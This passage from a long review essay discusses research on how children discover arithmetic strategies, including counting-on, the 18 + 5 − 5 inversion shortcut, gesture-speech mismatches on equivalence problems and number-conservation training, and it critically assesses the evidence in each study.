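A strategy that needs several skills to work on the same problem will be much less reliable than any one of them. Suppose counting-on needs three skills, each works half the time, and they succeed or fail independently. All three will then work together on 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the problems, or one in eight. The table gives the result for higher reliabilities, and its last column gives the chance that a child who tries counting-on for ten problems will succeed on at least eight.

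| Reliability of each skill | All three together | At least 8 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 84% |

Suppose each skill improves steadily from 0 to 1 over ten weeks, by 0.1 a week. The child can count on successfully only an eighth of the time after five weeks, about half the time after eight, and every time after ten. An observer who recorded only whether counting-on worked would see little change for a month and then rapid progress, although each skill had improved at a constant rate. A test that required eight successes in ten would exaggerate the effect, showing almost no progress until the skills were around 0.8 and then a steep rise.

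The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for counting-on:

- The skills have to be independent. If all three failed on the same problems, for instance whenever the child was tired, the strategy would work half the time when each skill did, and there would be no delay at all. The three skills of counting-on are probably not independent, because a child who can't count up from five can't reliably say "six" for the next dot either. Measured failures on the next dot then already include failures to count up, and multiplying the two counts some failures twice.
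- The skills have to improve over the same period. If two of them were already at 0.95 and the third rose steadily from 0.1 to 0.95, the strategy would improve in a straight line from 0.09 to 0.86.
- Every skill has to be necessary. A child who doesn't trust "five" to stand for the hidden row may count it silently and still get the right answer.
- The child has to try the strategy, which none of these numbers describe.

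The calculation is also better suited to explaining when a strategy becomes reliable than when it first appears. If each skill works 30% of the time, all three work together only 2.7% of the time. A child who tried counting-on for seven problems a session would still succeed about once in five sessions, so the first use could come long before the strategy is reliable. Chance would also scatter equally skilled children's first uses over many weeks, much like the discovery trials in Siegler and Jenkins's study.

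The Swiss data do not fit a simple version of this account. If children tried counting-on while its component skills were still unreliable, their early attempts should often have failed, but most were correct. There were few early attempts, and the coders may have classed some failed ones as "other". Still, children seem either to wait until they can nearly always carry out counting-on or to give it up quickly when it goes wrong. Something other than the reliability of the component skills seems to determine when they try it.

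### Having every part without using the strategy

Purpura, Baroody and colleagues (2012) note in *Fostering First-Graders' Reasoning Strategies with the Most Basic Sums* that many first graders can say which number comes after another but do not use this to work out sums. A child may know that eight comes after seven and still count out 7 + 1. These children lack only the realisation that adding one gives the next number, and more counting practice won't necessarily teach them that.

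Patterson and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test, summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*. Six first graders learned the parts of a strategy for adding larger numbers, which involved picking out the tens and ones digits, adding the tens and recalling simple sums. They mastered every part but did not combine them when given a complex addition problem. After the experimenter showed them how to apply the parts, they immediately solved random problems with sums up to 198. The study had only six children and concerned a different strategy from counting-on, but it is strong evidence that children can know every part of a strategy without combining them, because the experimenters knew that the children had mastered each part.

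This seems to conflict with Secada, Fuson and Hall's finding that teaching the missing skills was enough for most children. The difference may be that the skills of counting-on follow one another in a single count, so a child who has performed one is ready to perform the next. Adding tens and recalling 4 + 3 are separate exercises, and neither prompts the child to do both and combine the results.

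Even after children put these skills together and begin to count on, they sometimes return to counting-all for a while. *Intermediate Participatory Stages as Zone of Proximal Development Correlate in Constructing Counting-On* (Tzur and Lambert, 2011) examined why, by analysing how 37 first graders solved addition problems. Tzur and Lambert suggested that these children were at an intermediate stage at which they could use the new idea when something prompted it, but could not yet call it up on their own.

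The National Research Council recommends giving children larger numbers, or hiding one of the two sets of objects, to encourage them to look for a better procedure. Hiding a set also helps researchers tell whether a child has the skills needed to count on. A child who counts on when the first set is hidden, but goes back to counting-all when it is visible, has all the skills and is choosing not to use them. If the child fails when the set is hidden, a skill is probably still missing.

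This difference between children also matters for teaching. In *Efficacy of a Learning Trajectory Approach*, one group of children received arithmetic instruction that took them through successive levels of thinking, while another worked one-to-one with an instructor on story problems three levels above where they had started. The children taught level by level learned significantly more, including on the harder target problems, and the advantage was greatest for those who had known the least arithmetic at the start. Patterson's first graders, by contrast, had already mastered the parts and only needed to see how they fitted together. It seems that showing a child the whole strategy can work immediately if the child has already mastered its parts, but helps much less otherwise.

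There is some evidence against drawing this line too sharply. Poletti, Krenger and colleagues (2025), in *Finger counting training enhances addition performance in kindergarteners*, had worried that children who did not count on their fingers might lack the necessary number concepts, which would make teaching them the procedure pointless. But the training improved the children's addition. Either many of them already had the concepts and had not thought of using their fingers, or they acquired some of the concepts by practising the procedure.

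## The shortcut for problems such as 18 + 5 − 5

Some of the children who discovered the min strategy denied using it, even though the videotape showed that they had. Researchers can catch a mismatch like this only if the child counts aloud or on their fingers. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, avoided this limit by using problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add five and then subtract it, or notice that the fives cancel and just say "18". The shortcut is so much faster that researchers can usually detect it from the solution time, even if the child sits still and doesn't mention it.

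### Two measures on every trial

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether insights come suddenly and whether people are aware of them from the start. In some studies, such as Metcalfe's (1986), researchers asked people at intervals how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose steadily on ordinary problems, but on puzzles that required an insight they stayed flat until people had an answer. This shows that people don't notice themselves getting closer to an insight, but such ratings can't reveal progress that people are unaware of, so researchers also need a measure that doesn't depend on what people say.

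Problems of the form A + B − B are called inversion problems because adding and subtracting are inverse operations. The shortcut is to answer A without calculating. Starkey and Gelman reported in 1982 that even three-year-olds could solve 1 + 1 − 1, but a right answer doesn't show whether the child calculated. Bisanz and LeFevre (1990) therefore varied the size of B. A child who adds and subtracts B should take longer when B is larger, while a child who uses the shortcut should not. Only about 40% of the children they tested between first and fourth grade relied on the shortcut. Others calculated everything, and some used a method called negation, in which they counted up by B on their fingers, then put all the fingers down at once and said A.

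Comparing small and large values of B takes many trials, so it can't show what a child did on any one of them. Siegler and Stern inferred this from the time each trial took. Second graders who add by counting take roughly a second per count, so counting up five and back down five would take about ten seconds. Siegler and Roberto Araya report in a chapter of *Advances in Child Development and Behavior* (2005) that 92% of the solution times on inversion problems were either four seconds or less or eight seconds or more, with about as many fast times as slow ones.

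The children also gave a strategy report after each answer. Combining the two measures with the videotapes gave five categories.

| Strategy | Solution time | What the child says or visibly does on 18 + 5 − 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 8 seconds or more | Adds 5, then subtracts 5 |
| Negation | Not part of the rule | Adds 5, then says "18" without subtracting |
| Computation/shortcut | More than 4 seconds | Reports the shortcut, usually after starting to add |
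| Unconscious shortcut | 4 seconds or less | Shows no sign of calculating but claims to have calculated |
| Shortcut | 4 seconds or less | Shows no sign of calculating and says they didn't calculate |

Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, sets the limit for computation at eight seconds, but the 2005 chapter counts anything over four seconds as computation. The difference matters little, since only 8% of times fell in between. The four-second limit matters more, and it works only if B is large enough, because a child who counted up and then back down on 18 + 2 − 2 could finish in about four seconds.

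The videotapes support the division, since children visibly calculated on 80% of the computation trials and on none of the shortcut trials. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to the 2006 account, coders counted a trial as a shortcut only if the child showed no sign of calculating.

### The eight weekly sessions

Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. They randomly assigned these children to two groups. The blocked group received only inversion problems for four sessions, while the mixed group received both inversion problems and standard problems (A + B − C) in every session.

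| Session | Blocked group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 7 | 10 inversion, 10 standard | 10 inversion, 10 standard |
| 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 20 inversion | 10 inversion, 10 standard |
| 8 | Inversion, standard and new problems of similar appearance | Same as the blocked group |

The researchers used the two groups to test what they called the unconscious activation hypothesis. They supposed that each strategy has a level of activation, which rises as the child meets problems that suit it. At a moderate level the child uses the strategy without being able to report it, and at a higher level the child can also report it. If this is right, the blocked group should discover the shortcut earlier, use it more often, and take fewer trials to go from first using it to first reporting it. They should also carry it over more to problems that look similar.

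All of these predictions came true, but almost any theory would predict some of them. A child who sees only A + B − B for a whole session should notice the pattern sooner. The blocked group also saw twice as many inversion problems in those sessions. The researchers allowed for this by comparing only the first ten inversion problems per session, but from the third session on, the blocked children had still had more practice. The shorter gap between using and reporting the shortcut is better evidence for the hypothesis, because there would be no gap to shorten if children were aware of an insight from the start.

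### Using the shortcut before reporting it

Almost 90% of the children, about 27 of 31, used the shortcut before they first reported using it. The researchers had excluded eight children who already used it in the first session, and some of them may have been aware of it from the start. Even if all eight were, about 70% of the original 39 would still have used it before reporting it.

Solution times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before a child's first unreported use of the shortcut to 2.7 seconds on that first use. Some drop was inevitable, since the coders counted a trial as unreported use only if it took four seconds or less. But a child who was gradually getting faster at calculating would have had trials of five to seven seconds, and few trials fell in that range. Times then stayed between two and three seconds and did not change when children began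 to report the shortcut, so in speed, at least, the reported and unreported versions look like the same strategy.

In the blocked group, 80% of children reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it. In the three trials just before their first report, these children used the shortcut without reporting it 80% of the time, compared with 9% of the time across the whole study.

Most children had used negation before they first used the shortcut. A child who puts down five fingers at once has already seen that the subtraction undoes the addition. This is a large part of the insight, though the child still has to see it before adding. But negation did not lead straight into the shortcut. On the trials just before their first fast answers, children in the blocked group were consistently calculating in full again.

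Siegler thinks the children's behaviour changed suddenly while their activation and attention shifted gradually. He bases the claim about gradual shifts largely on SCADS*, a computer simulation of these results, because nobody can watch activation rise in a child. The children's records are compatible with this account but do not establish it. They show an abrupt change in how children answered, an earlier strategy that contained part of the idea, and a short delay before children could describe what they were doing.

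### Were the children really unaware?

Siegler and Stern claim in their abstract to have "unambiguous evidence" that people can discover strategies without conscious awareness. They counted a child's use of the shortcut as unconscious if the child answered too fast to have calculated but still claimed to have calculated. Siegler and Araya define "unconscious" as being unable to verbalise the strategy, and admit that this definition is limited because people who cannot speak can still be conscious. The data also don't quite establish that the children were unable to describe the shortcut, only that they did not mention it when asked.

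The children may instead have known they were using the shortcut but not said so. Second graders spend much of their mathematics time learning to calculate, and a child who has skipped the calculation may think that admitting it would sound like cheating. Siegler and Araya reply that nearly all of the same children reported the shortcut three to five trials later in the same session, which they should not have done if they were ashamed of it or unable to put it into words. *Unconscious Insights*, a short article about the experiment, makes the same point about verbal ability. Siegler and Araya add that most children did the same thing in the next session, using the shortcut without reporting it just before they began to report it.

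These replies answer objections based on anything that stays the same from trial to trial. They also rule out careless reporting. If children misreported a fifth of their shortcut trials at random, only about a fifth would claim to have calculated on their first fast trial, but almost 90% did. The explanation must therefore be something that changes over a few trials.

Growing awareness of the shortcut is one possible explanation, but a child's idea of what the experimenter expects could change just as quickly. A child might first give the answer that seems respectable, then become more candid after noticing that the experimenter accepts any answer. The second week's results are evidence against this explanation, because a child who had openly described the shortcut the week before had little reason to hide it again.

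Habit seems to me a harder explanation to exclude.

At the start of each session, children calculated for several trials and said so each time. A child who then sees the answer at a glance may give the same reply once or twice more out of habit. Or the child may think the question is about why the answer is right, and explain that 18 plus 5 minus 5 makes 18. In either case, the child might be aware of not having calculated. To separate habit from unawareness, a researcher could ask for a report only on the first fast trial, so that the child would have no earlier replies to repeat. The study is strong evidence that children use the shortcut before they report it, but weaker evidence that they are unaware of it.

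Later researchers have also questioned the two measures. Eaves, Gilmore and Attridge (2020), in *Investigating the role of attention in the identification of associativity shortcuts*, point out that solution times suggest which strategy someone used but do not prove it. They also cite colleagues who suspect that asking about strategies after every problem hints that a better one exists. If so, the questions may have helped the children in Siegler and Stern's study discover the shortcut or become aware of it sooner. But the questions can't explain why the blocked group was ahead, because both groups answered the same question after every trial.

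Eaves and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 108 adults, and asked about strategies only at the end instead of repeatedly. The adults solved problems such as 43 + 38 − 35, which are easier if they subtract first, mixed with equally hard problems on which subtracting first helps little. A computer program compared each person's times on the two types and marked a switch of strategy when subtracting first seemed to have made a lasting difference.

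In the first experiment, 76 people's times indicated a switch, but 15 of them did not report using the shortcut. The second experiment had 13 such people. Siegler and Stern's rule would suggest that these people used the shortcut unconsciously. Eaves and colleagues treated them as false alarms, because they might simply have become faster and because people in a pilot study had described their methods clearly and with certainty. The pilot also gives some reason for caution about the times. When the researchers told 20 people when to change strategy, the program marked the change too early for three of them.

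These results do not apply directly to the children. On 43 + 38 − 35, a person who uses the shortcut still has to calculate, so solution times distinguish the shortcut from full calculation less clearly than on 18 + 5 − 5. An interview at the end would also miss a period of unawareness that lasted only five trials. The study of the children does not seem to have been directly replicated with other second graders, so the figure of almost 90% is based on 31 children.

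### Back to calculating a week later

Once children in the blocked group had reported the shortcut, they used it consistently for the rest of the session. A week later, most had gone back to calculating. On each of the first four trials, fewer than 35% used the shortcut, but by the last trial more than 90% were using it again. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in later weeks, when children began with computation and negation and usually returned to the shortcut after four to six trials, somewhat sooner as the weeks went on.

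In Siegler and Jenkins's study, the children who seemed aware of the min strategy went on to use it much more than the others. But children who could describe the inversion shortcut still lost it for a few trials a week later. Most of them would have seemed to have learned nothing if tested at the start of the second week, though by the end of that week nearly all would have seemed to have mastered the shortcut.

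Not every new strategy fades like this. *What leads children to adopt new strategies?* (2006) describes five-year-olds learning class inclusion, the idea behind questions such as whether a bunch of roses and tulips contains more roses or more flowers. Once these children had discovered how to solve the problems, they rarely regressed. Hearing explanations of an adult's answers may have helped. Their old method of comparing the roses with the tulips also gave the wrong answer, whereas calculating 18 + 5 − 5 is slower than the shortcut but still correct, so children have less reason to abandon it for good.

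In the last session, the researchers gave children problems that resembled the old ones. The shortcut works on some of these, such as 18 − 5 + 5, but gives a wrong answer on others, such as 18 + 5 + 5 and 18 − 5 − 5. Children in the blocked group used it more often than children in the mixed group on both kinds of problem. This makes sense because the blocked group's earlier sessions contained only inversion problems, so these children could have got every answer right by saying the first number without checking the other two. Children in the mixed group had to look at the last two numbers to know whether the shortcut applied.

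The blocked children's fast answers may therefore have come partly from a habit of repeating the first number, and not from understanding that the fives cancel. This habit can't fully explain the unreported shortcuts, because it would have failed on half of the mixed group's problems, and most children in that group also discovered the shortcut. In sessions 5 and 7, when both groups had the same mix of problems, they used the shortcut about equally often.

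### Where children look

A child who reads 18 + 5 − 5 from left to right may start adding 18 and 5 before noticing the second 5. To use the shortcut from the start, the child has to compare the last two numbers before calculating. Siegler thinks shifts of attention like this play a large part in the discovery, but solution times and children's reports of their strategies do not show where a child is looking.

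Eye tracking can show this. Godau, Haider and colleagues (2014) used it in *Spontaneously spotting and applying shortcuts in arithmetic* to study two other shortcuts. They gave 20 children, aged 8.6 years on average, three-number addition problems, six to a screen. On the first two screens, the first and last numbers always added up to ten, as in 4 + 7 + 6. On the next two screens this shortcut no longer worked, but two of the six problems repeated the numbers of the problem above in a different order, so a child who had solved 8 + 5 + 7 could reuse the answer for 5 + 7 + 8. Nobody told the children about either shortcut.

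The children solved the repeated problems faster than comparable ones, and their eye movements between the lines fit the shortcut. They tended to look ahead while solving the first problem of a matching pair and back while solving the second. *Spontaneous Usage of Different Shortcuts Based on the Commutativity Principle*, an earlier study, had found similar patterns. The layout may explain some of the difference in where the children looked, since the first problem of a pair was always one line higher on the screen, with more below it to look at.

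The evidence for the shortcut through ten is weaker. The researchers expected children who quickly made ten from the outer numbers to spend a larger share of their fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, on the middle number. That share rose from the first screen to the second and fell when the shortcut stopped working, but it rose again on the last screen, where there was no ten to make. Practice with a new screen may have had the same effect as the shortcut.

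These patterns suggest that children search for a shortcut before they use it, and that the search changes when an old shortcut stops working. They also cast some doubt on solution times as a measure, because when several problems are visible, a child who looks ahead is already working on the next problem while being timed on the current one.

A second experiment tested whether finding one shortcut encourages children to look for others. The researchers gave 153 second graders and 140 third graders one of three warm-ups, followed by problems with repeated numbers. Children who had warmed up on sums that make ten benefited from the repeated numbers, but those who had warmed up on inversion problems such as 9 + 2 − 2 did not. The ten shortcut and the repeated numbers both depend on the principle that the order of addition doesn't matter, while inversion does not. The benefit therefore seems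 to have come from this shared principle rather than a general habit of looking for ways to save effort.

To test whether looking in the right place causes the discovery, researchers have to direct people's attention rather than only record children's eye movements, and so far they have done this with adults. According to Eaves and colleagues, Dubé and Robinson (2010) showed adults either the left or the right half of a problem for a quarter of a second before the whole problem appeared. On inversion problems, people who saw the right half first were faster and more accurate. On problems such as 7 × 9 ÷ 3, which are easier with the division first, it made no difference. Eaves and colleagues tried the same technique on problems such as 43 + 38 − 35 and found no effect, even when they changed the spacing to make the last two numbers stand out. Looking at the right-hand pair may be enough when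 it consists of two equal numbers that visibly cancel. With 38 − 35, people also have to realise that they can subtract first and think it worth doing.

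## Equations with numbers on both sides, and what children's hands show

The equation 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5 has numbers on both sides of the equals sign. Psychologists call this an equivalence problem, because the child has to know that the two sides of an equation stand for the same quantity. A child who overlooks where the equals sign is will usually get the answer wrong, unlike in 18 + 5 − 5, where it's possible to overlook the two fives and still calculate the right answer. Chesney, McNeil and colleagues (2014) cite a finding that nearly 80% of American children aged 7 to 11 get equivalence problems wrong.

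DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2011) put this down to early experience. The first equations children meet, such as 3 + 5 = __, have the equals sign at the end, and many children infer that it is an instruction to add up. The table shows two common wrong strategies and two correct ones, along with the pointing that goes with each, as described by Alibali, McNeil and Perrott (1998) in *What Makes Children Change Their Minds?*

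| Strategy | Working for 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5 | Answer | What the child points at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all | 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 | 17 | All four numbers, then the blank |
| Add to the equals sign | 3 + 4 + 5 | 12 | The three numbers on the left, then the blank |
| Grouping | 3 + 4, ignoring the fives | 7 | The 3 and the 4, then the blank |
| Equalise | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 | The left side with one hand, the right side with the other |

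Children can also get 7 by adding up the left side and subtracting the 5 on the right. This works on any problem of this kind, but grouping works only if the same number appears on both sides. On 4 + 3 + 6 = __ + 5, grouping the 4 and the 3 gives 7, but the right answer is 8.

Unlike counting-all, the strategies of adding all the numbers or adding only those before the equals sign give wrong answers, so a child who learns that their strategy is wrong has a strong reason to drop it at once.

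### Saying one strategy and pointing out another

Children explaining an answer at a blackboard usually point at the numbers as they talk, and some children's gestures show a different strategy from the one they describe. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) describes a child who had solved 5 + 3 + 4 = __ + 4 and said "I added 5 plus 3 plus 4" while pointing at the 5, the 3, both fours and the blank. The child's words described adding the numbers before the equals sign, but the gestures indicated adding all the numbers in the equation.

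Researchers call this a gesture-speech mismatch. To keep a child's words from influencing how the gestures are coded, one coder listens to the videotape with the picture off and another watches with the sound off. Researchers then compare the two codes for each explanation. Gestures are somewhat harder to code than speech. In *How Children Change Their Minds* (Alibali, 1999), a second coder agreed with the first on 90% of spoken strategies and 83% of gestured ones.

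In *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?*, Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1992) return to their 1988 experiment on whether mismatches predict learning. They taught 37 children aged 9 and 10, none of whom could solve any of six equivalence problems beforehand. Thirteen of the children had produced mismatches in at least half of their explanations. After the lesson, 62% of these 13 could solve both addition and multiplication versions of the problems, compared with 25% of the other 24. Church and Goldin-Meadow found a similar pattern in 1986 among younger children explaining whether pouring water into a different container changes the amount.

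The 1988 result is not very secure, though. Of the 13 frequent mismatchers, 8 succeeded, compared with 6 of the other 24 children. If one more of the 13 had failed, the difference would no longer have been significant on the researchers' own test. The result also depends on how they counted mismatches. Stone, Webb and Mahootian (1991) found that mismatches did not predict learning among 15-year-olds working on a problem about bending rods, but they left out every explanation without a meaningful gesture. Perry and colleagues objected that such an explanation contains only one strategy and should count as one without a mismatch. A child with two mismatches, one match and three explanations without meaningful gestures would produce mismatches a third of the time by their method and two thirds of the time by Stone's.

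When Perry and colleagues recounted their 1988 data in Stone's way, the advantage of the frequent mismatchers shrank to 53% against 38%, which could easily be chance. They took this as support for their own way of counting, but part of the original advantage may reflect a difference between children who gesture when they explain something and children who don't. Stone's count leaves out the seven of the 37 children who never gestured, yet both counts include 14 successful learners. None of the seven can therefore have learned to solve the problems, while nearly half of the children who gestured did.

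Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1993) followed children's explanations through the lesson. According to Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, these fourth graders began with a single wrong strategy in both speech and gesture, went through a period when the two did not match, and ended with a single correct strategy in both. Before the lesson, the 58 children whose strategies the researchers counted had an average of 1.28 strategies they expressed only in gesture, 0.28 only in speech, and 1.31 in both. A researcher who relied only on what the children said would have missed nearly half of these strategies.

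### Gradual and abrupt change within one lesson

A new strategy may appear in a child's gestures before it appears in speech, and an old one may linger in gesture, so a child who seems to switch suddenly may have been changing gradually. Alibali therefore examined both speech and gesture in 143 Chicago third and fourth graders who had got all six pretest problems wrong. In a session of about 40 minutes, each child solved and explained those six problems, then three more, then a final six. What the experimenter told each child during the first two of the three middle problems depended on the child's group.

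| Group (number of children) | What the experimenter told the child | Gained a new strategy | Changed abruptly | Average score on the final six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (26) | Nothing | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Feedback (29) | Whether the answer was right | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| Principle (28) | The same, and that both sides must add up to the same amount | 61% | 14% | 11% |
| Analogy (28) | The same, and that the equation must balance like a seesaw | 57% | 21% | 30% |
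| Procedure (32) | The same, and to add only the numbers that were not on both sides | 88% | 47% | 58% |

Alibali counted a change as abrupt if the child dropped every strategy used on the pretest, in speech or gesture, and used at least one new strategy on the final six problems. Any change in which the child kept an old strategy counted as gradual. Of the 117 children whose strategies changed, 24% changed abruptly. She concluded that gradual change was more common, though abrupt change was surprisingly frequent.

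The share of abrupt changes is higher if we count only children who found something new. Alibali's gradual changers include 34 children who dropped a strategy without gaining one. Of the 83 children who gained a strategy, 28 (about a third) changed abruptly. Among the 34 who began to describe a correct strategy in words, 56% changed abruptly.

Chance probably adds to the gradual changes too, because a child may not show a rarely used strategy in a set of six problems. Alibali estimated this risk as 0.8% for a child with three strategies, but her calculation assumes that the child uses all three equally often and gestures on every problem. If a strategy has only a 10% chance of appearing each time, a test with 12 opportunities will miss it 28% of the time. In the control group, which received no teaching or correction, 35% of children seemed to gain a strategy, always in gesture alone, and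 62% seemed to drop one. Some of these changes may be real, since explaining an answer can make a child think again. But none of these children changed abruptly, so chance is a less likely explanation for the abrupt changes.

Abrupt change was more common among children who had produced few mismatches on the pretest, partly because a child with one strategy has only one to drop. The procedure group happened to start with fewer strategies per child than the other groups (1.9 compared with 2.4 to 2.8). Even after Alibali controlled for pretest mismatches, though, children in the procedure group were more likely to change abruptly than those in the feedback group.

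The definition compares only the first six problems with the last six, so a child who wavered between old and new strategies on the three problems in between would still count as having changed abruptly. An abrupt change is thus a complete replacement within a few problems, slower than a switch from one trial to the next but much faster than the spread of the min strategy, which took weeks. Alibali suggested that earlier studies may have found gradual change because of the kinds of intervention they used. This seems plausible, since Siegler and Jenkins gave the children they studied no new method to copy, and the old methods still earned gold stars.

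The children who copied the procedure often learned little else. On a written test, 91% of the procedure group improved, compared with 36% of the analogy group. But the children who improved in the procedure group did so on an average of 5.9 of the 18 problems, compared with 11.9 in the analogy group. Almost nobody in the procedure group improved on problems without a repeated number. Five of its children seem to have learned just to add the first two numbers, which gives the right answer on 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5 but the wrong one on 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999), in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, also found that a lesson on the concept helped children with new problems more than a lesson on a procedure did.

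Bower reports that in Alibali's work, children who changed strategy abruptly did much worse than others on new problems with multiplication. This does not show that learning quickly makes learning shallow, because more than half of the children who changed abruptly in the 1999 study had been taught the procedure, and that lesson could explain both the speed of the change and the poor transfer. Children who learn from teaching also don't always do worse than those who already knew. In *An Examination of Third- and Fourth-Graders' Equivalence Knowledge After Classroom Instruction*, Adrien, Osana and colleagues found that pupils who had improved after classroom lessons on the equals sign did about as well on tests of equivalence as pupils who could solve the problems from the start.

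Alibali also expected children with many pretest mismatches to learn more, as such children had in 1988, but found no relation on any measure. She pointed out that in most groups few children learned anything, which could have hidden a relation.

### Noticing where the equals sign is

To solve 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, a child first has to notice where the equals sign is. Psychologists call the features a solver notices in a problem the solver's encoding of it. They can test encoding by briefly showing a child an equation and asking the child to reconstruct it from memory. McNeil and Alibali (2004) found that many children who had seen 7 + 4 + 5 = 7 + __ remembered it as 7 + 4 + 5 + 7 = __. These children had moved the equals sign to the end, where they were used to seeing it. Adding all the numbers is the correct strategy for the equation they remembered.

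Children who solve equivalence problems wrongly often misplace the equals sign in this way. This doesn't show whether the misplacement or the wrong strategy comes first, because a child who has learned a correct strategy also has more reason to look at the sign. Alibali and colleagues therefore tried to change the encoding directly. They gave four more problems to 51 fourth graders who had failed the pretest, without telling them whether their answers were right. One group saw black equals signs, a second saw red ones, and a third saw red ones and was told by the experimenter, "Make sure you notice where the equal sign is in the problem."

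Mismatches became less frequent in the first two groups and slightly more frequent in the third. Children in the third group were more likely to gain a strategy that they expressed only in gesture and to drop one that they had described in words. But almost all the new strategies were wrong. One child explained that he had switched the equals sign with the plus sign on the right, which made the problem 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = __, and then added all the numbers. He had evidently noticed where the equals sign was and moved it to fit his old strategy. Four weeks later, the groups no longer differed reliably in how much the frequency of their mismatches had changed.

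The researchers did not measure encoding in this experiment, so they could only infer that it had improved. If it had, the results suggest that noticing the equals sign can unsettle a child's strategies but does not supply a correct one. The 1999 study is consistent with this. No child in its control or feedback group began to describe a correct strategy, even though 38 of the study's 143 children had already expressed one with their hands, but not in words, on the pretest.

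### Two active strategies or an unused detail

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues think that a child who produces a mismatch has two strategies active at the same time, and that this makes the child ready to learn. Apart from the explanations themselves, their main evidence is a test in which children tried to remember a list of words while solving equivalence problems. Frequent mismatchers and other children both got nearly all the problems wrong, but the frequent mismatchers remembered fewer words. The researchers concluded that these children were working harder because they were considering two strategies per problem.

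Alibali and colleagues suggest that the gesture can instead reflect something the child has noticed about the problem but not used to solve it. An example in Scientific American's *Hands in the Air* fits this. A fourth grader writes 13 in the blank of 4 + 3 + 6 = __ + 6 and says he added the 4, the 3 and the 6, while holding one hand under each 6. He has noticed that the sixes match, but nothing he says or writes suggests he has thought of cancelling them.

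Neither the memory test nor the coding can distinguish between these explanations. Keeping an unexplained number in mind probably also takes effort. A child who has merely noticed the 5 on the right may point at it along with the other numbers, and coders will record this as the add-all strategy. For many mismatches, the second explanation seems to require fewer assumptions. It also fits Alibali's study, where gestured strategies disappeared easily. Of the children who had a wrong strategy only in gesture, 72% dropped at least one by the end of the session, while 40% of all children dropped a wrong strategy that they had described in words. Chance may account for some of this difference, since gestures were less frequent than spoken explanations.

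The two explanations may describe different points in the same process. Schwitzgebel (1999), in *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, argues that children must often spend time in between not understanding something and understanding it. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether the boy with his hands under the sixes has the idea of cancelling.

Children can put into words an idea they first expressed only in gesture, at least when an adult chooses the gesture. *Gesturing enhances learning in children* (Bownds, 2009) reproduces the summary of an experiment in which researchers told children how to move their hands during a math lesson. Children who made correct gestures learned more than those who made partly correct ones, who learned more than those who made none. The benefit depended on whether children went on to say what they had only gestured before. This is better evidence than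 the 1988 study that gestures can help cause learning, because the researchers decided which children made which gestures.

Later work has not settled how well spontaneous mismatches predict learning. In *How gesture promotes learning throughout childhood*, Goldin-Meadow (2009) still held that gestures are especially likely to reveal unspoken knowledge when a child is about to learn something. *Verbal imprecision as an index of knowledge in transition* (1999) found that four kinds of imprecise speech also predicted improvement, so gestures may be one of several signs that a child's explanation is becoming unsettled. The researchers concluded that adopting a new approach and dropping an old one may be independent processes. This agrees with Alibali's results, in which the lesson affected whether children gained a strategy and the number of strategies they started with affected whether they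 dropped one.

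## Number conservation and fair experiments, where wrong strategies persist

In Alibali's study, nearly half of the children who learned a procedure for equations dropped all their old strategies within one session. Wrong strategies don't always disappear so quickly. In two other tasks, people kept using them alongside better ones, and in one of those tasks most were still doing so after ten weeks.

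### Two rows of buttons

A number conservation problem tests whether a child knows that moving objects around does not change how many there are. An experimenter lays out two matching rows of buttons, spreads one out and asks whether one row now has more. Many five-year-olds choose the longer row. This is a reasonable guess in everyday life, since longer rows often contain more.

In *How Does Change Occur* (1995), Siegler worked with five-year-olds who could not yet solve number conservation problems. Each child had four training sessions and learned after every answer whether it was right. One group received only this feedback. A second group also had to explain their own answers. In a third group, the experimenter gave the right answer and asked the child, "How do you think I knew that?"

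The third group, who explained the experimenter's answers, learned most. Children who explained their own answers did no better than those who received only feedback. One likely reason is that a child who has just chosen the longer row will explain the choice by pointing to its length, which only repeats the mistake. To explain the experimenter's answer, the child has to look for a reason why the rows are still equal. Because asking children how they reached their own answers added little to the feedback, the result also reduces the concern that strategy reports speed up learning, at least for this task.

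Some children explained their answers by the length of the rows, some by what the experimenter had done to the rows, and some by counting the buttons or pairing them off. Others said they didn't know. Most children gave more than one kind of explanation over the study, and those whose explanations had varied more before the training tended to learn more from it. So even children who consistently failed the problems did not have a single wrong theory that the training then replaced.

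Siegler's training shows what can change a child's mind, but not necessarily what usually does. For this reason, Kuhn, Garcia-Mila and colleagues (1995), in *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition*, place his study halfway between a microgenetic study and a traditional training study. They wanted to see what people do when nobody corrects their reasoning.

### Fair and unfair comparisons

Kuhn and colleagues studied 15 fourth graders in New York, aged about nine or ten, and 17 adults aged 22 to 47 from a community college serving a similar population. Each person had two sessions a week for ten weeks, one on a physical problem and one on a social problem. The two physical problems were about the speed of model boats in a tank and of racing cars on a computer screen. The two social problems were about school records and ratings of children's television programmes. People worked on one problem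 of each kind for five weeks and then switched to the other two.

Every problem had five features, and people had to find out which ones affected the outcome. They chose one case at a time, predicted the result and then saw it. The interviewer asked what they had found out and how they knew, but never said whether their reasoning was sound. The table shows three runs of the boat problem, with outcomes that follow from how the tank worked.

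| Run | Boat | Weight on board | Water | Sail size | Sail colour | Zone reached in 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | No | Deep | Large | Red | Fifth |
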